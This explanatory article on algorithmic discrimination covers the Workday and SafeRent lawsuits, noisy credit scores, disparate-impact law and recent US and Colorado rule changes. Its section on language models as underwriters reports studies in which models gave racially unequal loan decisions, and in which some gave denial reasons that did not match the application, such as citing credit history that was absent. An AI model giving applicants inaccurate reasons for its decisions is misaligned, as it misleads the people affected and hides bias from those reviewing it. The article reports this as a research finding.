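The participants were not filling real jobs, and recruiters who have to work with the person they hire might take more care. The 90 per cent figure is also the maximum, not the average. But the result fits what happened at the American hospital, where doctors could override the software but corrected very little of its bias. It also means that reviewers won't reliably remove a model's bias, whether it favours White men or favours Black or female candidates.

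### Mobley v. Workday

The most important legal test of hiring software so far is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, a software vendor. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. His résumé lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which points to both his race and his age.

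Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He claims that Workday's tools learn from biased data and reflect employers' biases, and that its personality tests tend to screen out people with depression. Workday replied that it only sells software, so laws about employers don't apply to it.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). American discrimination law counts an employer's agent as an employer. Lin reasoned that whoever rejects applicants on employers' behalf can be liable, even if software does the work. She dismissed the separate theory that Workday is an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers.

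Lin supported her reasoning with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination, because they didn't intend to discriminate. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be. Mobley's own case went forward as a disparate impact claim, which doesn't depend on intent.

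In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people to join his age claim. The group, known as a collective, covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 and whom Workday did not recommend. Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone. One of its tools rates how well the skills in a résumé match those in the job advertisement as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and employers can turn it off. Lin answered in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation.

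Workday suggested the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. They had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the applicants' lawyers. The decision did not mean Lin thought the claim was true. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard Mobley had to meet as a low bar. Workday can ask the court to break up the collective once both sides have gathered evidence.

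On 22 June 2026, Lin let the case expand to include claims under California's employment law, even for applicants in other states, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its Californian headquarters. She also let one of the newer plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, pursue a disability claim, which HR Dive reports concerns asthma and cancer survivorship. Hughes alleges that the software can infer illness from medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery, a sort of proxy that a name-swapping audit can't detect.

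Workday won two points in the same ruling, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. Lin removed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday had discriminated when hiring its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission, not because she found them false.

No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. On 6 July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The case therefore continues before her.

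To win the age claim, the plaintiffs must show that older applicants did significantly worse, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the difference. Experiments on chatbots won't prove this, because they didn't test Workday's product. Workday has data from its own bias tests, but Law360 reports that in June 2026 the court let it withhold the data under attorney-client privilege. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California criticised the plaintiffs in a scheduling order for sending no subpoenas to third parties, although they had held a list of Workday's customers since October 2025. Those customers' records could show how applicants over 40 fared compared with younger applicants with similar qualifications.

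## Housing and neutral rules with unequal results

Suppose a landlord rejects everyone whose credit score is 661 or lower. The rule never mentions race, and changing the names on the applications would not change any decision. But Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page by lawyers for rejected tenants, cites an Urban Institute study that found median American credit scores in October 2021 of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for White consumers. If applicants resembled consumers in general, the landlord would reject about half of the Hispanic applicants, more than half of the Black ones and fewer than half of the White ones. This is disparate impact unless the landlord has a good enough reason for the rule.

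### What goes into a tenant report

To score an applicant such as the nurse, a screening company first searches its databases for credit, eviction and criminal records that match her name and other details. Her credit history may contain mistakes as well as debts that have nothing to do with renting. In a 2013 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 5 per cent of consumers had errors on their credit reports that could have led to worse loan terms, according to the privacy group EPIC's comment to the US housing department (2026). Black and Hispanic households have less wealth on average, so an unexpected bill is more likely to make them miss a payment.

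Eviction filings can include cases that tenants won. *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (2024) notes that they also leave out illegal evictions. The court orders in that study gave tenants' names but not their race or sex. A company that matches records by name alone can attach a stranger's eviction to an applicant, and this error is more likely in groups where many people share a few surnames. EPIC cites research in which Black renters had significantly higher rates of eviction and eviction filings than White renters.

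Criminal records depend partly on where police patrol, as the Oakland drug arrests showed. In 2018 the Connecticut Fair Housing Center and a tenant, Carmen Arroyo, sued the screening company CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, arguing that its product CrimSAFE disproportionately excluded Black and Latino applicants. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes how such a product can wrong a tenant by counting someone else's record or charges that prosecutors later withdrew. Accounts of the lawsuit's outcome conflict. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) lists an appeal as pending, while *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists the claim as denied but also notes a reversal by the appeals court.

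Small gaps add up when a landlord declines anyone who fails any of the three checks. Suppose each check passes 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another. If failing one check is unrelated to failing the others, 73 per cent of the first group and 51 per cent of the second pass all three, so the gap grows from 10 points to 22. In practice, debts and evictions often go together, so the real gap would be smaller.

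### Louis v. SafeRent

CoreLogic's screening business was later renamed SafeRent and soon faced a second lawsuit. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas had applied for flats in Massachusetts with housing vouchers, subsidies that a public housing authority pays directly to the landlord. In May 2022 they and a local non-profit sued SafeRent and a property manager, Metropolitan Management Group. They alleged that SafeRent's software gave disproportionately low scores to Black and Hispanic voucher holders, who were denied housing as a result.

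*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal article, reports that the plaintiffs alleged the score gave too much weight to credit history and did not properly account for the guaranteed income from the voucher. According to Cohen Milstein, vouchers cover more than 73 per cent of the rent on average. On a flat that costs $2,000 a month, the voucher would cover about $1,460 and the tenant would pay about $540. An old credit-card debt may be some reason to doubt that a tenant can pay $2,000 every month, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that she can pay $540. Landlords couldn't correct for this because SafeRent did not let them adjust the score.

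SafeRent argued that it wasn't liable because landlords made the final decision, as ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports. The US Justice Department filed a statement supporting the tenants on this point. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the housing discrimination claims against both companies go ahead, but dismissed claims under a state consumer law. She held that the Fair Housing Act can apply to a company that isn't a landlord. She also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that property owners relied solely on the score and that the score had a disparate impact, though they didn't have to prove either at that stage.

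The parties in the SafeRent case settled for $2.275 million. Judge Kelley of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts approved the settlement in the *Final Approval Order* (2024). It covered housing voucher users whom Massachusetts landlords had rejected because of their SafeRent Score. The covered period began in May 2020 for Black and Hispanic applicants and a year later for other voucher holders.

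SafeRent also agreed not to give a score, or a recommendation based on one, for applicants with vouchers for five years. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that a landlord who wants a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher. If SafeRent develops a new score, a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it, according to Fortune (2024).

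The order dismissed the claims against SafeRent and stated that the settlement was not an admission of liability, so no court has decided whether the score discriminated. The settlement does less for applicants without vouchers because SafeRent may still score them. The gap in credit histories between Black and White applicants affects them too.

### Do these records predict unpaid rent?

Landlords reply that people who have missed payments are more likely to miss them again. This is plausible, and one bad tenancy can cost a small landlord months of income. But the CFPB knew of no independently validated public evidence for tenant scores.

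Screening companies could test whether their scores predict missed rent by comparing tenants whom landlords accepted despite low scores with tenants who had high scores. The comparison should analyze voucher holders separately and count only the tenant's share of the rent. If voucher holders with low scores paid as reliably as those with high scores, the score would not predict missed rent for them, even if it did for everyone else. A landlord who accepts someone with a low score may have seen something reassuring in the applicant's file, so randomly accepted applicants would give better evidence.

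The companies should also compare the full score with a simpler one based only on past rent payments. If the simpler score predicted just as well and rejected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, using credit history would be hard to justify.

### Mortgages and noisy credit scores

Mortgage lenders have a stronger case than landlords for using credit scores, because the scores are meant to predict missed loan payments and lenders have long records to test them on. In 2023 lenders refused 16.6 per cent of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans and 5.8 per cent of non-Hispanic White applicants, according to *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). But *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that risk factors such as credit scores and debt explain most of the racial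 gap in denials. The remaining gap is one or two percentage points, and risk factors that the researchers couldn't observe directly explain at least some of it.

*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds gaps in access to loans between minority borrowers and otherwise identical White borrowers, even when they have the same loan officer. Automated underwriting, where software assesses the application, was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost.

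These comparisons take the credit score as given. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, asked whether the score is equally informative for everyone. They used credit reports on 50 million Americans and inferred race from names and addresses. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to repay, so the researchers checked whether those applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans or credit cards, in the next two years.

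Credit scores are commonly judged by how often they rank a random person who defaults as riskier than a random person who doesn't. On this measure, the widely used VantageScore 3.0 did 7 per cent worse for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent worse for applicants in the lowest quarter of incomes. This lower accuracy doesn't mean the score always erred against these groups.

Such noise is random and can help or hurt an applicant, whereas bias tends to go in one direction. In an invented example, a lender accepts anyone who scores 60 or more. Thirty reliable applicants should each score 70, and 30 unreliable ones should each score 50. The biased score is 20 points too low for everyone. The noisy score is 20 points too low for a third of each group, 20 points too high for another third and correct for the rest.

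| Score | Reliable applicants accepted | Unreliable applicants accepted | Reliable, after adding 20 points | Unreliable, after adding 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Noisy | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Adding 20 points fully corrects the biased score. If the lender adds 20 points to the noisy score, it accepts the ten reliable applicants it had rejected, but also another ten who are unreliable. The lender needs better information about each person to correct the noisy score.

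Noise in a score can look like bias. A very good score from a noisy system is partly luck, so the applicant's true risk is probably closer to her group's average than the score suggests. If two groups have different average default rates, people with the same score will default at different rates, even if the errors in each group average zero. Blattner and Nelson therefore warn against treating every calibration failure as evidence of bias.

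They also looked for the source of the noise. They built their own models from up to 219 facts in each credit report, then tried training a separate model for each group and giving minority borrowers more weight in training. Neither change made much difference. About half of the gap in accuracy came from differences in the reports themselves, such as few past loans or a short credit history. People who are refused loans also have less credit history to show when they apply again.

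To estimate how much this matters, Blattner and Nelson used the fact that American banks lend more freely just before inspections under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages lending in local communities. The banks would otherwise have narrowly refused the extra borrowers, so their repayments show how well the banks judge risk near the cut-off. They estimated that the random error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. In a simulation, making scores equally precise for both groups cut the gap in approvals by up to half. Nearly half of the extra minority approvals went to people who would have been efficient to lend to all along.

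Lenders can therefore be right that credit scores predict payment and still turn away good borrowers more often in one group.

### Machine learning and language models as underwriters

A better statistical method can widen the gap between groups. Stone Centre's *Predictably unequal?* summarises a 2022 study by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther, who used about 10 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They compared the default risks predicted by a traditional formula with those predicted by machine learning. About 65 per cent of White and Asian borrowers looked less risky under machine learning, compared with about 50 per cent of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

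The study attributes most of the effect to the new model's flexibility rather than to its working out borrowers' race from other facts. Suppose an old formula gives 100 borrowers in each of two groups a default risk of 8 per cent. A flexible model separates people with a certain combination of income and debt, whose risk is only 5 per cent, from everyone else, whose risk is 11 per cent. If 60 people in the first group have that combination and 40 in the second, the average risk becomes 7.4 per cent in the first group and 8.6 per cent in the second. The new predictions are more accurate, and they create a gap that the old formula did not show. The study also found that the new method would let more members of disadvantaged groups get a mortgage at all.

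Language models can also treat the same loan application differently because of race, which is harder to defend than a neutral rule with unequal results. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real loan applications from 2022, varying the applicant's race (Black or White) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The gaps were larger for applicants with low credit scores. Tests of eight models from three developers found similar patterns.

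In a separate set of real loans, Black and White borrowers had no significant difference in delinquency, so a lender could not defend the gaps in approvals and interest rates by saying that race predicted payment. That data covered only approved loans, so it doesn't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

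A later study casts doubt on that remedy. Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 applications that real lenders had denied, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and made a second version of each. The second version replaced the area's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region with a similar income level. The researchers kept everything about the borrower the same and never stated the applicant's race.

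Three of the four small open models tested denied the minority-area version of an application significantly more often. In New York, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 per cent of applications from Hispanic areas and 34.0 per cent of the same applications when the area was White. Telling this model to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points. But telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1, and a general instruction to obey fair-lending law widened the gap for another model, Qwen2.5-7B.

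The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions but gave different reasons for denials depending on the area. When it denied both the Hispanic-area and White-area versions of a New York application, it cited "other", a reason an applicant can do little with, for 51.3 per cent of the Hispanic-area versions and 7.7 per cent of the White-area ones. Another model cited credit history more often in minority areas, although the applications contained no credit history.

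The models had no credit scores, so they may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full application. The researchers also sent their instructions in a format that the models weren't trained on, which may have weakened the anti-bias prompts. None of the models was one of the larger commercial ones that lenders are more likely to use. A lender should therefore test its own system, including the reasons it gives, before relying on a prompt to make it fair. Agarwal and colleagues cite a survey in which 38 per cent of mortgage lenders already used some form of AI in 2024.

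### Who sees the advertisement

A neutral rule can also affect who hears about a home. In 2019 the US housing department brought a case against Facebook over housing advertisements, and in 2022 the Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company, Meta. *Beyond Explanation* puts the payment in the second case at $115,000, a trivial sum for Meta, but the settlement also required the company to change how it delivered the advertisements.

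An advertiser may ask to reach every adult in a city and still get a skewed audience. Meta's software predicts which users will respond to an advertisement and shows it to them. If White users have clicked on similar advertisements more often, the software may show them this one more often too.

Meta dropped a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and it built the Variance Reduction System. This system compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with everyone the advertiser was willing to reach. If half of the eligible users are Black but only 30 per cent of those who have seen the advertisement are, the system adjusts later delivery to bring the two figures closer. It needs an estimate of users' race to do this, so it is not race-blind. It also does not affect what happens when people who saw the advertisement apply and the landlord orders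 a screening report.

Complaint figures are a poor guide to how often algorithms discriminate, because people rarely complain about an advertisement they never saw, and rejected tenants seldom learn how the software scored anyone else. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) counts 20,805 housing discrimination complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. More than 55 per cent concerned disability, and complaints about race fell. The Alliance is an advocacy group that brings such complaints itself. In one of them, it alleges that the company Tenant Turner used software that stopped voucher holders from booking viewings. *Bridging Research Gaps* lists that complaint as pending in 2025.

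The Alliance argues that fewer complaints do not mean less discrimination. Its figures leave out cases handled by the housing department and by state and local agencies, because the department refused to share the data. Funding cuts also forced some groups that take complaints to close temporarily. In the report's chapter on AI, which covers federal housing agencies, estate agents and property insurers, the Alliance calls 2025 "The Year of Institutional Adoption and Deregulation". According to EPIC, which opposes the change, the housing department proposed in January 2026 to remove its rule on disparate impact and leave the matter to the courts.

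## Unequal treatment and unequal effects in law

The housing department's proposal concerns only one of the two kinds of discrimination in American law. The other, disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. A court asks whether the employer would have rejected the same applicant if she had belonged to another group. Disparate treatment doesn't require ill will. An employer who admires women but won't give them heavy work, for fear they will hurt their backs, still treats them differently because of their sex.

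Disparate impact doesn't depend on motive. A neutral practice that has a substantially worse result for one group is still legal if the employer has a good enough reason for it and no other practice would work as well while doing less harm.

The hypothetical firm that trained a model on prejudiced managers' marks could break either rule. When the model includes a column for applicants' group, it takes ten points off everyone in group B. This is disparate treatment, even though the managers have retired. Once the firm replaces that column with the applicant's district, the model no longer uses a protected trait, but group B gets almost as few interviews as before. A rejected applicant must then rely on disparate impact, unless she can prove that the firm chose district to keep group B out.

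### From Griggs to Inclusive Communities

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The original text had no separate rule for neutral practices with unequal effects, although one clause barred employers from classifying workers in ways that would "adversely affect" their status because of these traits. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, used high school diplomas and general intelligence tests to decide who could get its better jobs. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that the company introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. The lower courts still found no intent to discriminate.

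In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that used high school diplomas and tests to select workers. Neither was significantly related to doing the work. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. The Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". This protection comes from the statute. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids only intentional discrimination.

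The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon company whose cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and whose other workers were mostly white. It held that workers couldn't sue over that difference alone and had to identify the practice that caused it. It also made the workers prove that the company's justification was inadequate.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 reversed the ruling on justification and wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The act also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs based on race or sex. The invented firm therefore couldn't add ten points to every group B applicant's score, even if that would exactly undo the old managers' prejudice.

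In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. An advocacy group had alleged that Texas gave too many tax credits to housing in mostly minority inner-city areas and too few to housing in white suburbs. Calkins and Walz, in *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, an article for landlords, quote the Court's explanation that disparate impact liability helps plaintiffs counteract "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus". But the Court also warned that liability based on a statistical gap alone would raise serious constitutional questions. Both supporters and opponents of disparate impact now cite the ruling.

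### The three steps

Under the 1991 act, the applicants must first show that a particular practice causes an unequal effect. Under the firm's district model, 38 of every 100 applicants from group A get interviews, compared with 22 of every 100 from group B. With the aptitude test alone, 40 of every 100 from each group would get interviews, so the deduction for district causes the difference. Outsiders can rarely separate the parts of a commercial model this way, but the act lets applicants challenge a whole selection process if they can show that its parts can't be separated.

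The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The statute defines neither phrase. The firm could truthfully say that its model predicts managers' marks better than the aptitude test does, but this shows very little because the marks reflect prejudice.

If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less unequal results. They would propose using the aptitude test alone, which finds the most able applicants and treats the groups equally. However, if the court measures effectiveness by agreement with the managers' marks, the test looks worse than the model, and the applicants lose unless they persuade the court that the marks are wrong.

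### The four-fifths rule

The statute doesn't specify how large a gap has to be, but the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, supply a rule of thumb. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the result is below four-fifths, or 80 per cent, the agencies generally regard it as evidence of an unequal effect. Suppose 60 of 100 men pass a test and 45 of 100 women do. The ratio is 45/60, or 75 per cent, so the employer needs to justify the test. If 48 women passed, the ratio would be exactly 80 per cent, and the rule would not require a justification. For the firm's district model the ratio is 22/38, or 58 per cent.

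The rule can miss a real gap in a large group. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted Black-named candidates at 98 per cent of the rate for White-named ones. That ratio easily passes the rule, but on a large hiring platform thousands of people could miss out on an interview because of the gap. The Guidelines partly allow for this, since a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant.

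When groups are small, luck can decide whether an employer passes the test. If an employer interviews half of its majority applicants and has ten minority applicants, it passes by interviewing four of the ten and fails by interviewing three. A fair employer who gives everyone a 50 per cent chance will sometimes interview three or fewer, while a biased one who gives minority applicants only a 35 per cent chance will sometimes interview four or more. The table treats the majority's rate as fixed at 50 per cent.

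| Minority applicants | Chance that the fair employer fails | Chance that the biased employer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 49% |
| 100 | 2% | 17% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | Less than 0.1% |

Under the Guidelines, a large gap may mean little when the numbers are small, but a significance test doesn't solve this problem. With ten applicants, the result would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if the employer interviewed one of them or none. The biased employer would do that about 9 per cent of the time, so the test would nearly always miss the bias. The Guidelines also require checks only for groups that make up at least 2 per cent of the local labour force or the workforce, which leaves out Native Americans in much of the United States.

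A pattern that can't be detected among ten applicants may be clear among ten thousand, so an employer could combine several years of applications, and a software vendor could combine the records of all the employers that use the same model. The analyst would have to compare applicants for the same kinds of job, because a group that mostly applies to selective employers will have a lower overall success rate even if every employer treats it fairly.

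### Does the law push employers to decide by race?

The fullest official case against disparate impact comes from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises federal agencies on the law. Its premise, which few people dispute, is that nearly every job requirement excludes more people from one group than from another. The lawyers argue that an employer that could be liable for any such gap has a reason to watch the racial results of its decisions and change them. Defending a useful test may cost more than changing the results. The Guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for one common kind of study used to show that a test predicts job performance.

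*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, which made the Black pass rate 54 per cent of the white rate. The city feared a lawsuit and threw out the results, so firefighters who had earned promotion didn't get it. The Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case.

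Defenders of the doctrine reply that a gap alone never establishes liability, since an employer can justify the gap by showing that the test is useful. Racial quotas don't protect an employer. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 per cent of Black candidates and 80 per cent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23 per cent of the Black candidates and 14 per cent of the white ones, and argued that this made up for the test. The Court disagreed, because the Black workers who failed the test had still lost their chance at promotion.

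The lawyers could answer that employers respond to the risk of being sued, and that a balanced workforce attracts fewer lawsuits despite *Teal*. This is plausible, but they base their opinion on court cases and give no figures on how many employers change decisions for this reason.

Their next, more contentious premise is that an employer who adopts a neutral rule to change the racial balance intentionally discriminates against the group that loses. This describes New Haven well. It describes less well an employer who finds that a diploma requirement would exclude many Black applicants, checks whether people with diplomas do the job better, learns that they don't, and drops the requirement before anyone applies. Race prompted the check, but every applicant then faces the same rule and nobody loses an earned promotion. In *Ricci*, the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a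 test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

The Office of Legal Counsel seems committed to accepting some changes of this sort, because it allows that an employer who refuses an equally effective alternative with less unequal results may be hiding an intent to discriminate. Adopting the alternative can't always be discrimination if refusing it can be evidence of discrimination. The disagreement is therefore about alternatives that cost more or work slightly less well. The Office would let the employer reject those, while the older reading of the law gives a judge more room to ask whether the extra benefit is necessary.

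The argument's last premise is that the government may not make private employers do what the Constitution forbids the government itself to do. Defenders of disparate-impact law can accept this premise, but they deny that a duty to justify or drop harmful requirements makes anyone discriminate.

### Past wrongs and hidden intent

The moral case for disparate impact draws on an argument by the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018). Hellman says that someone compounds an injustice by treating a person worse because of a disadvantage the injustice caused. She holds that people have a reason to avoid doing this even if they had no part in the original wrong. In a 1997 article she discussed insurers that refused to cover battered women. The insurers may have been right that these women faced a higher risk of injury, but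 the refusal further disadvantaged them because of their partners' violence.

The Black men in *Griggs* had gone to inferior, segregated schools in North Carolina, and Duke Power then used their lack of diplomas to keep them out of better-paid jobs. Screening applicants by credit score can have the same effect when the score reflects debts that a family with more inherited wealth would have avoided.

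Opponents reply that Duke Power didn't run the schools. The Court said in *Inclusive Communities* that defendants shouldn't be liable for racial disparities they did not create, and the government's lawyers rely heavily on this. But on Hellman's view, the duty doesn't depend on blame for the original wrong, and other considerations can outweigh it. For example, a hospital may refuse to hire someone as a surgeon if she never learned surgery, even if she was unjustly kept out of medical school.

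A harder objection is that injustice happens to individuals, while disparate impact compares groups. If Duke Power drops the diploma requirement, a Black applicant who went to an excellent school in another state benefits too. A white applicant from a terrible school was also wronged, but his disadvantage doesn't show up in a comparison by race. A defender can say that employers seldom know what each applicant suffered, so group figures are the best evidence they have. This resembles the argument for judging visa applicants by nationality, but here the group average is evidence about a rule, and no applicant gets a worse decision because of it.

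The practical argument for prohibiting unequal effects is that plaintiffs can rarely prove intent to discriminate, and with software there may have been no such intent. The people who built the American health software chose to predict costs, which an insurer would naturally want to know, and missed how this would harm Black patients.

The government's lawyers would still let plaintiffs use statistics as evidence of intent, but only when the circumstances make intentional discrimination likely. That could expose a prejudiced manager who hides behind a pointless test, but it would do nothing about an honest mistake with a plausible purpose, like the cost label. Someone who thinks the law should punish only wrongdoing may accept this result, even though the patients would still have missed out on care.

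Once researchers auditing an algorithm have shown its developer a better label that costs no more, the developer's refusal to switch begins to look deliberate, even by the Office of Legal Counsel's standard. But a company can avoid such evidence by not having its algorithms audited. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), labour economists have seen fewer new clients in recent years for audits that could reveal large gaps between groups.

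### What the American government has changed

President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate-impact liability can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so federal agencies have carried it out by changing their own rules and no longer bringing disparate-impact cases. The effect varies by area of law.

For police forces and hospitals, the relevant law is usually Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. A 2001 Supreme Court ruling left only the government able to bring disparate impact cases under it. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules, and Calkins and Walz expect this to end disparate impact under that law. The transport department made the same change in June 2026, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact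 to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a similar rule from the health department. Residents who object to patrols based on a crime forecast would now need evidence of intent to win a Title VI case.

The CFPB changed its credit rules in April 2026, effective 21 July. Since 1977, its regulation had said that Congress intended an "effects test" for lending. The new version says that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for one. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the consumer law group NCLC, explains that a neutral criterion now counts as discrimination only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to help or harm a group. NCLC thinks this misreads the statute, and the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule. Critics quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump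 CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) say discrimination will be much harder to prove as lenders rely more on AI. Mortgage applicants can still use the Fair Housing Act, but people seeking car loans or credit cards may have to depend on state law.

In housing, the January 2026 proposal does not appear to have become final. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) argues that its rules are much less useful now that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The proposal would leave the Fair Housing Act and the *Inclusive Communities* ruling in place, so tenants could still bring cases like the one against SafeRent, but with less official help. In September 2025 the department told its staff to prioritize intentional discrimination, and it withdrew its 2024 guidance on AI in tenant screening and housing advertisements.

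The most far-reaching argument concerns employment. On 4 June 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted a plan never to file a disparate impact lawsuit, as The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) reports. Five days later the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in its opinion that employers need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are presumptively job related. A vendor could easily argue that a résumé score deserves the same presumption.

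The lawyers rejected the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact but kept a much narrower version. Some news reports wrongly said they had declared disparate impact unconstitutional. Their opinion doesn't bind courts, and workers can still sue under *Griggs* and the 1991 act. The opinion also expressly leaves out age discrimination, so it doesn't address the age claim against Workday.

The four-fifths rule may soon no longer be federal guidance. In July 2026 the federal personnel office, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC's plan to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. The government's agenda projected that the rescission would take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Employers would then lose a familiar way of checking for a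 gap, though plaintiffs would still have to show one.

### Colorado and the other states

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that gave developers and users of high-risk systems a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The law never came into force. Governor Jared Polis criticised its complexity when he signed it, and businesses lobbied against it. In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued, claiming that the law violated free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case, and Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement.

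On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement that takes effect in January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it. The new law drops the duty of care and the requirements to assess systems and manage their risks, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* sets out what remains. A company must tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, and must explain an unfavourable result within 30 days. People can ask the company to correct wrong data, but it doesn't have to correct a score or prediction. They can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable.

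Colorado has thus replaced a duty to prevent group errors with remedies for individual cases. If an applicant's file includes a stranger's debt, she can have it removed. But if a model takes nine points off her score because of where she lives, she has nothing to correct, because her address is accurate. A reviewer might help her, but the model would still take nine points off the next applicant from her area. Colorado's older discrimination laws still apply, and the new act divides liability under them between developer and user according to fault.

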